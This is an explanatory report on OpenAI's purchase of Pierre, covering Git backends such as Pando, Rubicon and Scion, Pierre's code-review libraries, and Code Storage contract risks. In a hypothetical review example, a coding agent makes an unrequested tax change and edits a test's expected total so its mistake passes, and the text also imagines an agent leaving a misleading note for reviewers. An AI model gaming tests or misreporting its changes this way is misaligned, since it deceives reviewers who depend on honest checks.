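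Small packfiles pile up quickly. Each has its own index, and Git may have to search many of them to find one object. Pando repeatedly merges small packfiles into larger ones in the background. OpenNET's *Компания OpenAI представила Pando, высокопроизводительный бэкенд для Git* (2026) compares this with log-structured merge trees, which many databases use for the same purpose. The different packfile sizes also help determine what Pando sends. A client that last fetched an hour ago needs a few small files, while one that last fetched a month ago can take a large file covering most of the gap and some small ones for the rest.

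### What OpenAI reports from production

Median push latency fell by nearly 80%, but the earlier system was already failing under its load. The median doesn't measure the slowest pushes, which are often the ones that hold people up. OpenAI also reports that merging has become more reliable.

Pando sends out nearly a petabyte of Git data a day, or around 40 terabytes an hour on average. PyTorchKR reports a peak of more than 57 terabytes in an hour, which is only about 40% above that average. Most of the clients downloading this data are probably machines that work around the clock, because traffic mainly from people at their desks would vary much more between day and night.

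The system went from design to production in ten weeks. One engineer designed it, and a team of Codex agents wrote it in the programming language Rust. OpenNET adds that the developers used TLA+ and Lean, two languages for writing designs and proofs that a computer can check. This seems a sensible precaution, because the worst bugs in this kind of software depend on the exact timing of several events, and ordinary tests easily miss them.

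### GitHub's own replacement

In October, Celenza (2026) warned in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* that writes to GitHub were accelerating and that this growth was straining systems all repositories depend on. *Inside GitHub's new Git storage architecture* (Raman and Celenza, 2026), published on 5 November, describes GitHub's new design, Rubicon, which has much in common with Pando.

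In the design Nesbitt summarises, Spokes remains at the front but now sends each request to disposable machines whose disks hold only temporary copies. A machine that receives a push uploads the packfile to Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage, then records the branch's new position in Ref-CAS, a service that keeps a log in several copies. Enough of those copies must agree that the branch still has the expected old value. A push waits only for other pushes to the same branch. Separate machines merge the packfiles and, before publishing a merged file, check that it contains exactly the same objects as the files it replaces.

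In GitHub's internal tests, one repository accepted 7,200 pushes a second from 5,000 agents working at once. That is more than 20 times the rate Cursor reports for Continuity. If each agent pushed again as soon as its last push finished, a push took about 0.7 seconds on average. The system is still in a limited private preview, and GitHub plans a broader rollout for early 2027.

| Design | Authoritative record | What a push waits for | Use by early December 2026 |
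|---|---|---|---|
| Spokes | Complete repositories on several servers | Replies from the servers that hold copies | GitHub's established system |
| Continuity | A log in object storage | The repository's single log index | Cursor's code host, Origin |
| Pando | Packfiles in blob storage, refs in a database | Other pushes to the same branch | OpenAI's monorepo |
| Rubicon | Packfiles in blob storage, refs in a replicated log | Other pushes to the same branch | Private preview at GitHub |

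GitLab may also make object storage its authoritative record. *Scaling Git* (pks-gitlab, 2026) proposed this in June, but GitLab has not committed to the design. The idea of storing packfiles and refs separately is older than any of these projects. Martí notes that Microsoft's Azure DevOps already keeps packfiles in blob storage and refs in an ordinary database. Pando's main additions are its weaker guarantee and its reuse of packfiles.

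### Keeping Git or replacing it

Anthropic had a similar problem with its monorepo. Merges rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day in September, and the test system made around 25 million checkouts a day, or about 800 for every merge. In five months, Anthropic replaced Git for the monorepo with its own system, Scion.

Every full Git clone contains the whole history, so that people can work offline. Scion is designed for clients that are always online. It keeps the history in a log on Spanner, Google's distributed database, and the server searches the history and performs the merges. Clients fetch only the files and folders they request. According to Nesbitt, Anthropic reports that Scion uses 200 times less processing power and memory than the Git mirrors it replaced. The programmer Simon Willison compared Scion to Subversion, one of the centralised systems common before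 Git.

An engineer on Databricks' source-control team, who writes as typesanitizer, was less impressed, and Nesbitt relays two of the engineer's criticisms. The first is that much of Scion's design, including server-side history searches and per-folder access rules, already exists in Mononoke, Perforce and Piper, older systems for very large codebases. The engineer also asked why Anthropic needed several hundred Git mirrors at its peak, when Databricks serves its test jobs from fewer than ten, with help from local reference copies that it refreshes every two hours.

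This criticism weakens the claim of a 200-fold saving more than it weakens the case for Scion. If the old mirrors were inefficient, a better arrangement of ordinary Git servers might have saved much of the same money. But the comparison with Databricks is inexact, because the history of its main branch takes up 20 to 50 GB while Anthropic's takes up almost 100 GB, and the two companies may run very different numbers of tests.

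Replacing Git lets a company drop features it doesn't need, especially storing the full history on every machine. But the company must then provide its own versions of tools that Git users already have, and its engineers and agents must learn them. Anthropic can require that of its own staff. OpenAI kept Git partly to preserve existing workflows and partly so that people outside the company could use its improvements. Pando's results suggest that Git's storage format and protocol were not the main obstacle at OpenAI, at least at its present size. Anthropic's monorepo might be a harder case. Neither company has published a test of both approaches on the same traffic.

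A company can also keep Git for finished commits and use another system while agents are still working. DeltaDB, from the team behind the code editor Zed, records an agent's individual edits on top of a Git commit. Several agents can then combine their work before any of them makes a new commit. This would mean fewer pushes, but the Git server would still have to deliver the results to every test machine.

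### How Pando and Code Storage might fit together

In *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (2026), 听雨 suggests that Pando solved the problem for OpenAI's own engineers and that Pierre will bring code storage to Codex users. In *OpenAI收购神秘团队！奥特曼要在Codex里再造一个GitHub* (2026), 新智元 expects Pierre's entire technical foundation to move into Codex. OpenAI has promised only to bring Code Storage's features to Codex, and has not announced whether they will run on Pierre's servers, on Pando or on something new.

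OpenAI has not published Pando's server code, but OpenNET reports that it may do so later and is considering giving outsiders access to the technology. OpenAI also wants to use Pando to coordinate large groups of agents that change the same code in real time. Code Storage already has much of what a public version of Pando would need, including an API, access tokens, billing and paying customers. Pando would give Code Storage a way to handle many simultaneous writers without the voting that slows down Spokes. Pando and Code Storage both use ordinary Git, so OpenAI could in principle move a customer's repositories from one to the other with few changes to the customer's programs.

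The two systems have very different traffic, however. OpenAI built Pando for one huge repository whose readers nearly all have the trunk already, so it can easily reuse packfiles. Lovable creates more than 8 million repositories a week on Code Storage, most of them presumably small and with few readers. Reusing one reader's packfile for another would save little if most of these repositories rarely have more than one reader.

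Large numbers of repositories also cause failures. Enroute, another Git server, used to run a separate voting group for every repository. Nesbitt reports that with 2,048 simultaneous writers across 100,000 repositories, late status messages set off thousands of needless elections, and the slowest 1% of pushes took at least 83 seconds. After all elections moved into one central log, Enroute's measured throughput reached 24,000 pushes a second across 300,000 repositories. Pando isn't known to use a separate voting group for each repository, but OpenAI has reported results only for its monorepo, so Pando's performance with millions of small repositories is unknown.

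Pando's blob storage could still suit Code Storage's idle repositories. Pierre charges 25 times as much for hot storage as for cold, probably in part because hot repositories occupy fast disks on several servers. There would be less reason for such a large difference if the system kept everything in blob storage and used disks only as a cache, though OpenAI might not pass on the savings.

OpenAI would also have to keep each customer's code separate. Pando's links point to packfiles in shared caches, which is fairly safe when all the readers work for one company. On a public service, a link that reached the wrong customer could expose private code, so the caches would have to restrict access as strictly as Code Storage's tokens do now.

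If Pierre's customers moved to Pando, the weaker guarantee would not affect most of their programs. A platform that compares several agents' attempts by commit identifier would get the same answer as before, but one that lists all the branches could no longer assume that the list shows them all at the same moment.

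## Trees, Diffs and Highlights: reading and reviewing code

Code Storage and Pando store the code that agents write, and Pierre's three open-source libraries help people read it. Trees draws the file list, Diffs displays the changes, and Highlights colours code by its grammar, so that comments, text strings and keywords look different from one another. Programmers build all three into their own applications.

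The Pierre developer amadeus (2026) wrote in *On Rendering Diffs* on 29 May that Diffs had come out about six months earlier, which would be around the end of 2025. Trees was at version 0.0.1-beta.2 when Pierre Computer Company put up an undated preview site for it. Highlights, the newest, is still in beta. Deutscher calls the libraries popular but gives no figures. The best evidence of their popularity is their use in the Codex app.

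### From two versions to a diff

Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to stop customers from buying items that are out of stock. The agent changes the checkout code as follows:

| Line | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cart = load_cart(user)` | `cart = load_cart(user)` |
| 2 | `total = add_prices(cart)` | `check_stock(cart)` |
| 3 | `total = add_tax(total)` | `total = add_prices(cart)` |
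| 4 | `charge(user, total)` | `charge(user, total)` |
| 5 | `send_receipt(user)` | `send_receipt(user)` |

The line that adds up the prices has only moved down, but a program that compared the versions line by line would report that lines 2 and 3 had both changed. A diff program instead looks for the longest sequence of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, which here has four lines. It reports the remaining lines in the old version as deletions and those in the new version as additions.

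To find the sequence, let L(i, j) be the length of the longest one shared by the first i old lines and the first j new lines. If i or j is 0, so is L(i, j). If old line i and new line j are identical, L(i, j) = L(i−1, j−1) + 1. Otherwise L(i, j) is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). The program fills in a table of these values and then traces its way back from the last entry, L(5, 5) = 4, to see which lines matched. There is one deletion (5 − 4) and one addition (5 − 4):

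```
@@ -1,5 +1,5 @@
 cart = load_cart(user)
+check_stock(cart)
 total = add_prices(cart)
-total = add_tax(total)
 charge(user, total)
 send_receipt(user)
```

The table has 25 entries for two five-line files, but 100 million for two 10,000-line files. By default, Git uses a faster method that Eugene Myers published in 1986. It takes less time when there are fewer differences, which suits Git because successive versions of a file are usually nearly the same.

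This kind of diff compares text, so it can make a change look bigger than it is. If an agent splits one long line into three without changing what the code does, the diff shows one deletion and three additions. Difftastic, a separate open-source tool, compares the syntax of the two versions and can ignore such reformatting. In May, amadeus listed "semantic diffs" among Pierre's plans for its own library.

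### Views, comments and Edit mode

Diffs can compare two versions of a file, or it can display a patch, which is a text listing of differences already produced by Git or another program, like the block above. Pierre Computer Company's documentation for the library, *@pierre/diffs*, describes two layouts. The default puts the old version on the left and the new one on the right. The other, called unified or inline, puts deletions and additions in one column, as in the patch above. The inline layout leaves more width for each line, while the side-by-side layout makes it easier to read either version from top to bottom.

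Diffs also marks the words that differ within a changed line. If an agent changes a timeout from 30 seconds to 300, Diffs marks the number, so the reviewer doesn't have to compare the two lines by eye.

Diffs folds long stretches of unchanged code, and clicking a fold reveals 100 more lines. A patch usually contains only a few unchanged lines around each change, so the application has to supply the full files before the reviewer can unfold the rest. The full files matter because the code that explains a change is often further up the file.

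An application can attach comments or other notes to any line on the old or new side. It can also place a note above the first line for remarks about the whole file.

Edit mode turns the diff into an editor. It must be fairly new, since in May amadeus still listed "lightweight editing" as a future plan. A reviewer who spots a wrong value can correct it there instead of writing a comment and waiting for the agent to fix it and push again. Each open file has its own editor. If an edit adds or removes lines, Diffs repositions existing comments so they stay beside the code they refer to.

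The application still has to save the edited file and commit it. It should also rerun the tests, because a correction made during review is new code that nobody else has checked.

A separate experimental feature displays merge conflicts with buttons for choosing between the two versions. Conflicts are likely to be common when several agents work on the same project, but Edit mode doesn't work on files with conflicts yet.

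### Drawing only the visible rows

A browser represents a page as a tree of elements, and each line of a diff needs several of them. GitHub's *The uphill climb of making diff lines performant* reports that the site's older design used about 10 elements per line in the inline layout and 15 in the side-by-side one, not counting any added for colouring. In extreme cases, a pull request page had over 400,000 elements, used more than 1 GB of memory and became almost unusable.

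The usual solution is virtualization, drawing only the rows on the screen and perhaps a few above and below. GitHub's *Crafting a better, faster code view* (2023) gives the example of a 10,000-line file with about 75 lines on the screen. At 15 elements a line, drawing only those lines would reduce the total from 150,000 elements to 1,125. GitHub found that a page that had taken 27 seconds to appear took less than one with virtualization.

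The application has to determine which lines belong at each scroll position without drawing the lines above them. CodeView, the part of Diffs that handles large reviews, starts by estimating a file's height from its number of lines. If each line is 20 pixels high, a 10,000-line file is 200,000 pixels high, and someone who scrolls halfway down should see line 5,001 at the top of the window. For a diff, CodeView also adds the height of the separators between the changed sections.

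Comments and wrapped lines make these estimates wrong. CodeView measures each section after drawing it and stores the correction. The correction could make the code jump while somebody is reading, so before each update CodeView records the first fully visible line and its position in the window. If the update moves that line, CodeView adjusts the scroll position to put it back.

Very fast scrolling can also leave the reader with a blank screen, because the browser may move the page before the application has drawn the next rows. Drawing many extra rows would help, but it would use up some of the memory that virtualization saves. In CodeView, the block of drawn rows scrolls normally until its end reaches the edge of the window, then stays there until new rows are ready. If the block is 2,000 pixels high and the window 800, the reader can scroll through 1,200 pixels before the block stops.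 The reader may then briefly see old rows instead of a blank screen, although according to amadeus, Safari can still show blanks during very aggressive scrolling.

Rows that aren't on the screen still have to be kept in memory. Pierre tested CodeView on the changes between versions 6 and 7 of Linux, a patch of more than 700 MB. Some JavaScript engines store a short piece of text as a reference to the longer text it came from, so keeping a single line could keep the whole patch in memory. Copying each line let the browser discard the original. An AI agent spent about an hour trying variations of the code, and memory use fell from 2.4 GB to 1.15 GB. Processing time fell by about 80%.

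Anyone can try CodeView on DiffsHub, a demo site that Pierre announced on 20 May 2026. Replacing `github` with `diffshub` in the address of a public pull request opens the same changes there.

GitHub has made similar improvements. It first simplified the code behind each line. In a pull request with 10,000 changed lines, this cut the delay between a click and the visible response from about 450 milliseconds to 100 on a deliberately slowed laptop. The number of page elements fell by only 10%, so most of that gain came from doing less work per line. For the largest pull requests, GitHub then added virtualization, which cut the delay from 275–700 milliseconds or more to 40–80. *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app* (Gimeno, 2026) describes rebuilding that app's diff view to open a million-line pull request with hundreds of comments. Pierre's work on large diffs is impressive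 for such a small company, but GitHub, OpenAI's main competitor, already has similar technology.

Virtualization also prevents a browser's own "find in page" command from finding text in rows that the application hasn't drawn. This is one reason GitHub uses virtualization only for its largest pull requests. GitLab's *Reusable Rapid Diffs (RRD)* proposes to stop using virtualized scrolling for diffs and do most of the drawing work on the server. CodeView also has trouble with extremely long lines, because it can skip whole rows but must draw all of any row that is visible.

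### Colouring code as it arrives

The colour of a line of code can depend on lines far above it. If a comment opens on line 10 and closes on line 40, everything in between is part of the comment, even if it looks like code. A highlighter therefore reads from the top and keeps track of its state, such as whether it is inside a comment or a text string.

A simple highlighter starts over from the beginning of the file whenever the text changes, so it repeats a lot of work when an agent is streaming a file and new text arrives many times a second. An incremental highlighter saves its state at the end of each line so it can resume there and read only the new text. It may have to redo the last word, because the first half of a keyword can look like an ordinary name.

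The same method works for edits in the middle of a file. If a reviewer changes line 200, the highlighter resumes from the state it saved at the end of line 199. It stops once its state at the end of a line matches the one it saved there before the edit, because everything further down would come out the same. Changing a number normally means recolouring only one line, while typing the symbols that open a comment can mean recolouring hundreds.

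The method is well established. xi editor's *Rope science, part 11* (2017) describes an algorithm that updates the colours when the text changes, with the same result as recolouring from the beginning. A highlighter documented on docs.rs lets text editors save its states. Shiki, Diffs' default highlighter, has an add-on that colours a language model's output piece by piece. Pierre advertises streaming and live editing as features of Highlights, which probably relies on the same principle.

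Diffs also shows code as plain text first and colours it in the background, so the reviewer can start reading immediately. It keeps recent colouring results in case the reviewer scrolls back.

Pierre wrote Highlights by hand in the text form of WebAssembly, a low-level format that browsers can run quickly. Pierre Computer Company's *Highlights, from Pierre* reports that Highlights supports 84 languages and can replace Shiki in Diffs with a change to one setting. In a test on 5 October 2026, it processed a 517 KiB TypeScript file 298 times as fast as Shiki and used 50 MiB of memory, compared with 155 MiB for Shiki's JavaScript version.

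Another test, on 21 October, compared several highlighters on 5.56 million characters of JavaScript:

| Highlighter | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Highlights | 0.08 |
| gpu-lexer | 0.40 |
| Sugar High | 0.76 |
| Prism.js | 0.99 |
| Highlight.js | 1.35 |
| Starry Night | 10.5 |
| Shiki | 28.3 |

Shiki is by far the slowest of these, so comparing Highlights with Shiki alone makes Highlights look faster than comparing it with most of the others would. Highlights is about 12 times as fast as Prism.js and five times as fast as gpu-lexer. The test doesn't measure quality, as Pierre acknowledges, and the programs produce different kinds of output. gpu-lexer uses a small AI model to predict a label for each piece of code. Ding reports in *27.5KB language-agnostic WebGPU syntax highlighter* that 12.57% of these labels differ from Shiki's.

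The test file is also an odd choice because it is minified JavaScript, which packs a program into very long lines to save space, and Diffs by default doesn't colour lines of more than 1,000 characters. The minified code was probably unusually hard for Shiki. At the speed in this test, Shiki would need about a third of a second for an ordinary 2,000-line file, assuming 35 characters a line, but amadeus estimates that such a file takes only a few milliseconds. Somebody who opens one normal file is unlikely to notice a difference between the two highlighters. Highlights should be more useful when an application has thousands of files to colour, or when an agent is constantly adding text.

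### Checking a change to five files

The agent that changed the shop's checkout code would probably have to change other files too. Suppose it modifies `checkout.py`, `messages.py` and `test_checkout.py`, adds `stock.py` and deletes `old_stock.py`. A reviewer then opens the change in the Codex app. The steps below use features of Trees and Diffs, though OpenAI decides which ones to turn on in Codex.

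The reviewer first looks at the file list. Trees can mark files as added, modified or deleted. It also marks any folder that contains a changed file, so the reviewer can find all five changed files without opening every folder. It can combine a chain of folders that each contain only one other folder into a single row. In a project with hundreds of files, this saves a lot of clicking.

`stock.py` is a new file, so Diffs shows every line as an addition and the reviewer just reads it. In `messages.py`, the agent has added a sentence to tell customers that an item has sold out, and the reviewer can check it in a few seconds.

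In `checkout.py`, the diff shows the new stock check and the deleted tax line. Nobody asked the agent to change the tax. The deletion might be a mistake, or it might fix a double charge if `add_prices` already includes tax. The reviewer can't tell from the diff, because `add_prices` is in `prices.py`, a sixth file that the agent didn't change. The reviewer opens that file from the file list and finds that the prices don't include tax.

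The test file contains a second problem. All the tests pass, but only because the agent changed the expected total from 24.00 to 20.00 to match its mistake. Diffs marks the changed number. A reviewer who had looked at the test file first, or relied on the passing tests, could easily have approved the change.

The reviewer can use Edit mode to restore the tax line and the old total in under a minute. The application can then save both corrections and rerun the tests.

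That leaves `old_stock.py`, which Diffs shows as a long list of deleted lines. The reviewer needs to know whether any other part of the project still uses the file. Reading the deleted lines won't help much with that, so the reviewer has to search the project or rely on the tests.

### How far a better display helps

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Trees and Diffs make it easy to review and browse large amounts of code without sacrificing performance. The evidence for the performance claim is good, but the tests that Pierre and GitHub describe measure speed, memory use and response times, not how many mistakes reviewers find or miss.

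Quicker responses save only a little time. If each click on a very large pull request takes 60 milliseconds instead of 500, a reviewer who clicks 300 times saves a little over two minutes. Being able to look at the whole change is probably the larger benefit. amadeus complains that some review tools show only one file at a time when a change is large, or make the reviewer load each file separately. Reviewers who have to do that may well skip some files.

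In a discussion reproduced on the site tech-for-dev, a commenter called nerdypepper described the display of massive diffs as "cool but ultimately a gimmick" and asked when anybody would actually read a diff of 500,000 lines. Nobody will, however smoothly the page scrolls, because reading one line a second without a break would take about 139 hours. The commenter wanted code hosts to offer comparisons based on syntax instead, which would at least reduce the number of lines to read.

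The objection holds for the most extreme examples, but many changes are large without being absurd. GitHub reports that its largest 5% of pull requests have more than 10,000 lines, including the unchanged lines around each change. Much of a large agent-written change may be test data or other generated files that a reviewer can skim. A fast display helps the reviewer get past those files and find the few hundred lines that need careful reading.

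Reading a change is harder to speed up than drawing it on screen. In the checkout example, Diffs made both suspicious changes easy to see, but to decide they were wrong, the reviewer had to know that the agent had no reason to touch the tax, and had to look in a file that wasn't part of the change.

Other interface changes might do more to help reviewers understand the code. An application could use the notes in Diffs to show the agent's reason for each change beside the line, or list the files in an order that makes sense to a reader. Pierre's founders wanted to do both in their first review product, so the team has thought about this for years. But the agent's reasons could also mislead reviewers. If the agent had claimed in a note that the prices already included tax, it would have sounded plausible, and a busy reviewer might not have opened `prices.py` to check.

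A good test would assign reviewers at random to different interfaces, give them agent-written changes with known mistakes, and record how long they take and which mistakes they miss. Both measurements matter because a smoother interface could also lead people to approve changes too quickly. OpenAI has the users and the tools to run such a test in Codex.

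## What users and customers can rely on after the sale

Once the deal closes, anyone who builds a review tool on Diffs or keeps repositories on Code Storage will depend on OpenAI. They have three quite different kinds of assurance:

- **A licence already granted.** Pierre has released Trees, Diffs and Highlights as open source, and people who have those versions can keep using them whatever OpenAI does next.
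- **A contract.** Code Storage customers have one with Pierre. A new owner has to respect it, but only while it lasts, and either side can end it.
- **A public statement of intent.** OpenAI's promises to keep the libraries open and to let customers carry on using Code Storage belong here. They have no end date and no penalty, so a customer would find them hard to enforce in court.

### Is open source enough?

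The usual argument that users of the libraries are safe has three premises: released versions keep their licence, anyone may fork the code (start a separately maintained version), and someone capable will maintain the fork if OpenAI neglects or closes the libraries.

Users can rely most on their right to keep using versions already released under an open-source licence. Under some common licences, such as Apache 2.0, this right is explicitly irrevocable. The equally common MIT licence doesn't use the word, but lawyers generally read it the same way. However, no licence obliges the owner to keep the files online, so a cautious user keeps a copy.

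Anyone may fork an open-source library, but the fork gets only the code. In *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, Robertson (2026) uses seven forks to examine who keeps the name, the domain, the update channel and the right to relicense. Applications install and update Diffs through the package name `@pierre/diffs`, which OpenAI will control. A fork would need a new package name, and every application would have to switch to it.

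OpenAI will also control Pierre's copyrights. A company normally owns what its employees write, while outside contributors keep the copyright in their own work unless they have signed it over. If the licence is permissive, like MIT or Apache, the outsiders' copyrights hardly limit OpenAI, because it could include their work in a closed version as long as it kept the required notices. OpenAI could therefore release the next version of Diffs under a stricter licence, or not release it at all. Deutscher reports that OpenAI will keep offering Trees and Diffs under "an" open-source licence, which need not be the present one. OpenAI could keep that promise and still cause trouble for some commercial products by switching to a licence that requires users to publish their own modifications.

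Other companies have closed popular projects in this way. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Dawn, 2026) presents a study with Matt Germonprez of three cases in which a company changed a project's licence and members of the project responded with a fork. Elasticsearch was forked as OpenSearch, Terraform as OpenTofu and Redis as Valkey. The companies justified the change by accusing others of freeriding. OpenAI has less reason to change the licence, since it makes its money from Codex rather than from selling Diffs, but it might come to see a rival coding agent that used Diffs for its own review screen as a freerider.

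The three cases show that a community can organise a large fork, but not how often this happens, because the study chose projects that had one. Large companies depended on all three projects, and some, like Amazon with OpenSearch, could pay for the work. Diffs has no comparable group of known backers, but it is much smaller than a database, so one company could probably keep a private fork working in its own product.

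A fork of Highlights would be harder to maintain, since few programmers can comfortably edit hand-written WebAssembly. But applications that use Highlights within Diffs can go back to Shiki, so they have less need for a fork.

OpenAI will employ the maintainers and decide what they work on, so features that Codex needs will presumably come before features that other users need. For example, OpenAI will decide whether users ever get the "semantic diffs" that Pierre had planned. This problem is more likely than a change of licence. A library can remain open source, with regular releases, and still stop being much use to outsiders. A fork would solve this only if somebody wanted the missing feature enough to maintain the rest of the library too.

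### What happened to Astral's tools

The nearest precedent is Astral, which makes open-source tools for Python and agreed in March 2026 to join OpenAI's Codex team. Its tool uv installs packages and manages Python environments, Ruff checks and formats code, and ty looks for type errors, such as using text where a program needs a number.

Like Pierre's users, Astral's users received a public promise. Astral wrote that OpenAI would continue supporting the tools after the deal closed and that the team would keep building in the open.

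Willison (2026), in *Thoughts on OpenAI acquiring Astral and uv/ruff/ty*, was optimistic about the team but less sure about the deal. People had downloaded uv more than 126 million times in the previous month, so much Python work depended on it. Willison expected OpenAI wanted both the products and the engineers, but warned from experience that such deals can later become talent-only acquisitions. In what Willison called a "bad version" of the deal, OpenAI would use uv as leverage against Anthropic. OpenAI also had little record of maintaining open-source projects it had bought.

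Willison then considered forking as a way out. Armin Ronacher, whose own tool Astral had merged into uv, had judged in 2024 that uv was "very forkable" even in the worst case. On the day of the announcement, Douglas Creager of Astral similarly wrote that nobody could guarantee how motives would change over the years, but that with permissive licences the worst case was "fork and move on". This assurance depends on the licence rather than the buyer, and it is more honest than what most companies offer when they are sold.

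A commenter in fuzzy's Lobsters thread about Willison's post asked who would fork uv, since "clicking fork is the easy part" and finding money and a capable team is much harder. Another replied that businesses depending on uv would probably pay for a fork if OpenAI broke it, as they had for OpenSearch. Both are probably right, so a fork is a better safeguard for uv than for a library with fewer users.

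Nobody has had to find out so far. Astral has continued to make substantial releases:

- Westbrook (2026), in *Ruff v0.16.0*, announced on 23 July that Ruff would apply 413 of its rules by default, up from 59.
- Astral's *Release 0.12.0* (2026) followed for uv on 28 July, four months after version 0.11.0.
- On 13 October, Sklenka (2026), in *Bringing uv and ty together*, introduced an experimental link between the two tools, while adding that each should stay usable by itself and work with other people's software.
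- Marsh (2026), in *ty 1.0*, declared ty ready for production on 1 December.

The ty release is the best evidence of sustained work. On a standard set of tests, ty's beta reported 224 false errors and missed 405 real ones. It now reports 14 false errors and misses 13. Monthly downloads rose from 1.7 million in October 2025 to 49.6 million a year later. Those are file downloads, many of them by automated systems, and downloads of its older competitor mypy also grew more than threefold. Still, a 29-fold increase would be surprising for a tool its owner had abandoned.

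At least some of the people are still there too. Marsh, Astral's founder, wrote the ty announcement, and on 7 November a developer of uv published *What makes uv slow?* (2026), a long technical account written as "we". There is no sign that OpenAI has changed the tools' licences or that a prominent fork has appeared. In *OpenAI to acquire Astral*, a thread on the Python community's forum, one participant argued that a fork would be premature because Astral was paying for far more development than any fork could, so the original would remain better as long as the team stayed mostly intact.

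Others in the thread preferred to make uv less necessary. One participant suggested giving pip, Python's older installer, a cache of packages shared between projects, which is the main source of uv's speed. Another wanted to move python-build-standalone, a set of ready-made copies of Python that many packaging tools use, to Python's official site so that no single company would own it. Users of Diffs can also reduce their dependence on it by keeping their own code separate enough that they could replace the library.

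The record is encouraging for Trees and Diffs, but it covers less than nine months, and OpenAI needs these tools itself. OpenAI now uses ty as the default type checker for many millions of lines of its code, and the Codex app depends on Trees and Diffs. OpenAI would have less reason to support one of these tools if it stopped needing it, or if a competitor started to benefit from it more than OpenAI did.

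Astral also had a paid service called pyx, a private registry for organisations' Python packages. It is a closer parallel to Code Storage than uv is. Neither Astral nor OpenAI mentioned pyx when they announced their deal, whereas the Pierre announcement included a sentence about Code Storage customers. Willison doubted that pyx made sense within OpenAI.

### What the Code Storage contract allows

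Some of Pierre's customers compete with OpenAI. Amp sells a coding agent, and Lovable and Bolt generate the kind of applications that people can also ask Codex to build. If these companies stay with Pierre, OpenAI will store their users' code, set their storage prices and be able to see how fast they are growing.

Users and customers can't use the standard contract to stop the sale. Pierre Computer Company's *Terms of Service* (2025) lets either side transfer the agreement without consent to a company that takes over its business by merger or purchase. If OpenAI buys Pierre's shares, Pierre doesn't need to transfer the contract because it remains the other party.

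Customers' best protection is the data clause. They keep ownership of what they upload, and Pierre may copy and use it only to provide the service and carry out its other duties under the agreement. The same limit would bind OpenAI if it took over the contract. It would be hard to argue that training a model for Codex on Lovable's repositories was part of storing them.

However, Pierre can propose new terms by email, and a customer who doesn't object in writing within ten business days has accepted them. A customer who does object presumably keeps the old terms, but Pierre can then end the contract.

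Either side may end a customer's contract at any time and for any reason. The contract then ends on the last day of the month in which the other side receives notice, so a customer may have anywhere from a full month to less than a day to leave, depending on when the notice arrives.

| Event | Time the standard terms give the customer |
|---|---|
| A new owner takes over the contract | None |
| Pierre ends the contract | Until the end of that month |
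| Pierre changes the terms | Ten business days to object |
| Pierre adds a company that will handle personal data | Ten days to object |
| Pierre schedules maintenance | At least 24 hours' warning |

A customer could therefore get less notice of a permanent shutdown than of a planned one-hour outage. The service level agreement doesn't help, because it commits Pierre Computer Company to a level of availability but not to keeping the service running for any period.

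The right to use Code Storage ends with the contract, and the terms include no grace period for collecting repositories. A customer could argue that its code is confidential information, which the other party must return or destroy on request, but that clause sets no deadline. The terms also exclude claims for lost data or business and cap most other claims at the previous twelve months' fees, which would be $120,000 for a platform that pays $10,000 a month.

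The terms also forbid customers from using the service "for the benefit of a third party". Read literally, that rules out Lovable's entire use of the service, because Lovable stores other people's projects on it. Pierre may suspend a customer who breaks any term. The restriction is probably another line from a contract written for a different product. Pierre advertises Code Storage for this purpose, so a court would be unlikely to take the restriction literally. But a customer that competes with OpenAI should still get it removed.

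The confidentiality clause protects business plans, technology and similar information that customers make available. The clause is less clear about figures that Pierre measures itself, such as the number of repositories a customer creates each day. The Codex team could learn a lot about a rival's growth from these figures, and the standard terms don't require OpenAI to keep its storage staff separate from that team.

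Pierre Computer Company's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) is stricter, but it covers only personal data. Pierre must follow the customer's instructions, may not sell the data or use it for other purposes, and must let the customer delete or copy it when the contract ends. The names and email addresses in a commit would normally count as personal data, but most of the code would not.

The addendum's annex describes the service as a platform for developers to "host, review, and collaborate on code", and lists only data about authorised users. This fits Pierre's first product better than Code Storage. Poke, for example, uses Code Storage to keep its assistant's memories of the people who text it, and those people aren't authorised users. The addendum's general definition of personal data is broad enough to cover these memories, but Poke would be wise to have the annex corrected.

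Customers also have a right to know which other companies handle personal data for Pierre. Pierre Computer Company (2026) last updated its list on 12 October, when it included Amazon and Google but not OpenAI. If OpenAI's staff or servers start handling the data while Pierre remains a separate legal entity, Pierre should have to add OpenAI to the list and email customers beforehand. If OpenAI replaces Pierre as the party to the contract, customers may not get this notice.

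All of this applies to customers who clicked "accept" on the public terms. A signed order form can change those terms. Lovable, Bolt and Amp haven't published their contracts, which may well include longer notice periods or stronger limits on the use of their data.

### Moving to another Git host

The code itself is easy to move. A customer can copy a repository with standard Git commands and push it to another server with its history intact. Commit identifiers stay the same, so a platform's records of which commit belongs to which task remain valid. Code Storage can also synchronise repositories with GitHub, GitLab, Bitbucket and several smaller hosts, so some customers already have a second copy.

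However, an ordinary clone leaves out ephemeral branches, so the customer has to promote them or copy them separately. The customer also has to make separate copies of notes attached to commits and large files stored through Git LFS, an extension that keeps those files outside the normal history.

Most of the work is in the customer's own software, which relies on the API calls of Code Storage. Another host may offer similar calls, but the customer's programmers would have to rewrite theirs to match, and would need substitutes for any that were missing. They would also have to replace:

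- the tokens that the customer signs itself, including the branch rules inside them
- ephemeral branches, perhaps with ordinary branches under a special name and a program that deletes old ones
- the automatic messages that tell the customer's systems about each push

Customers who offer Git access under their own web address can point that address at a new host without asking users to change anything.

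Moving 10,000 GB elsewhere would also cost a customer $1,500 at Pierre Computer Company's listed download price. Reading a cold repository makes it hot, and a week at the hot rate would add up to $8,400 unless the customer deleted each repository after copying it.

The number of repositories may be a bigger obstacle than their size. A platform that creates 8 million a week, as Lovable does, has more than 400 million after a year. Copying 250 a second nonstop would take about 19 days, and the platform would first have to rewrite and test its software. A month's notice would therefore be very tight, and a few days would be far too short. The sensible way to leave is to create new projects at the new host first and move old ones gradually. A customer can do this only if it starts before anyone gives notice.

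A customer that left Pierre would also have to choose a new host. GitHub and Cursor's Origin belong to companies that sell coding agents, so moving to either could leave it depending on another competitor. It could avoid that by running its own servers, but most of these customers came to Pierre so that they wouldn't have to.

### How much OpenAI's promise adds

No customer appears to have commented publicly on the sale. The praise from Lovable's engineer in Pierre's case study came three months before the announcement.

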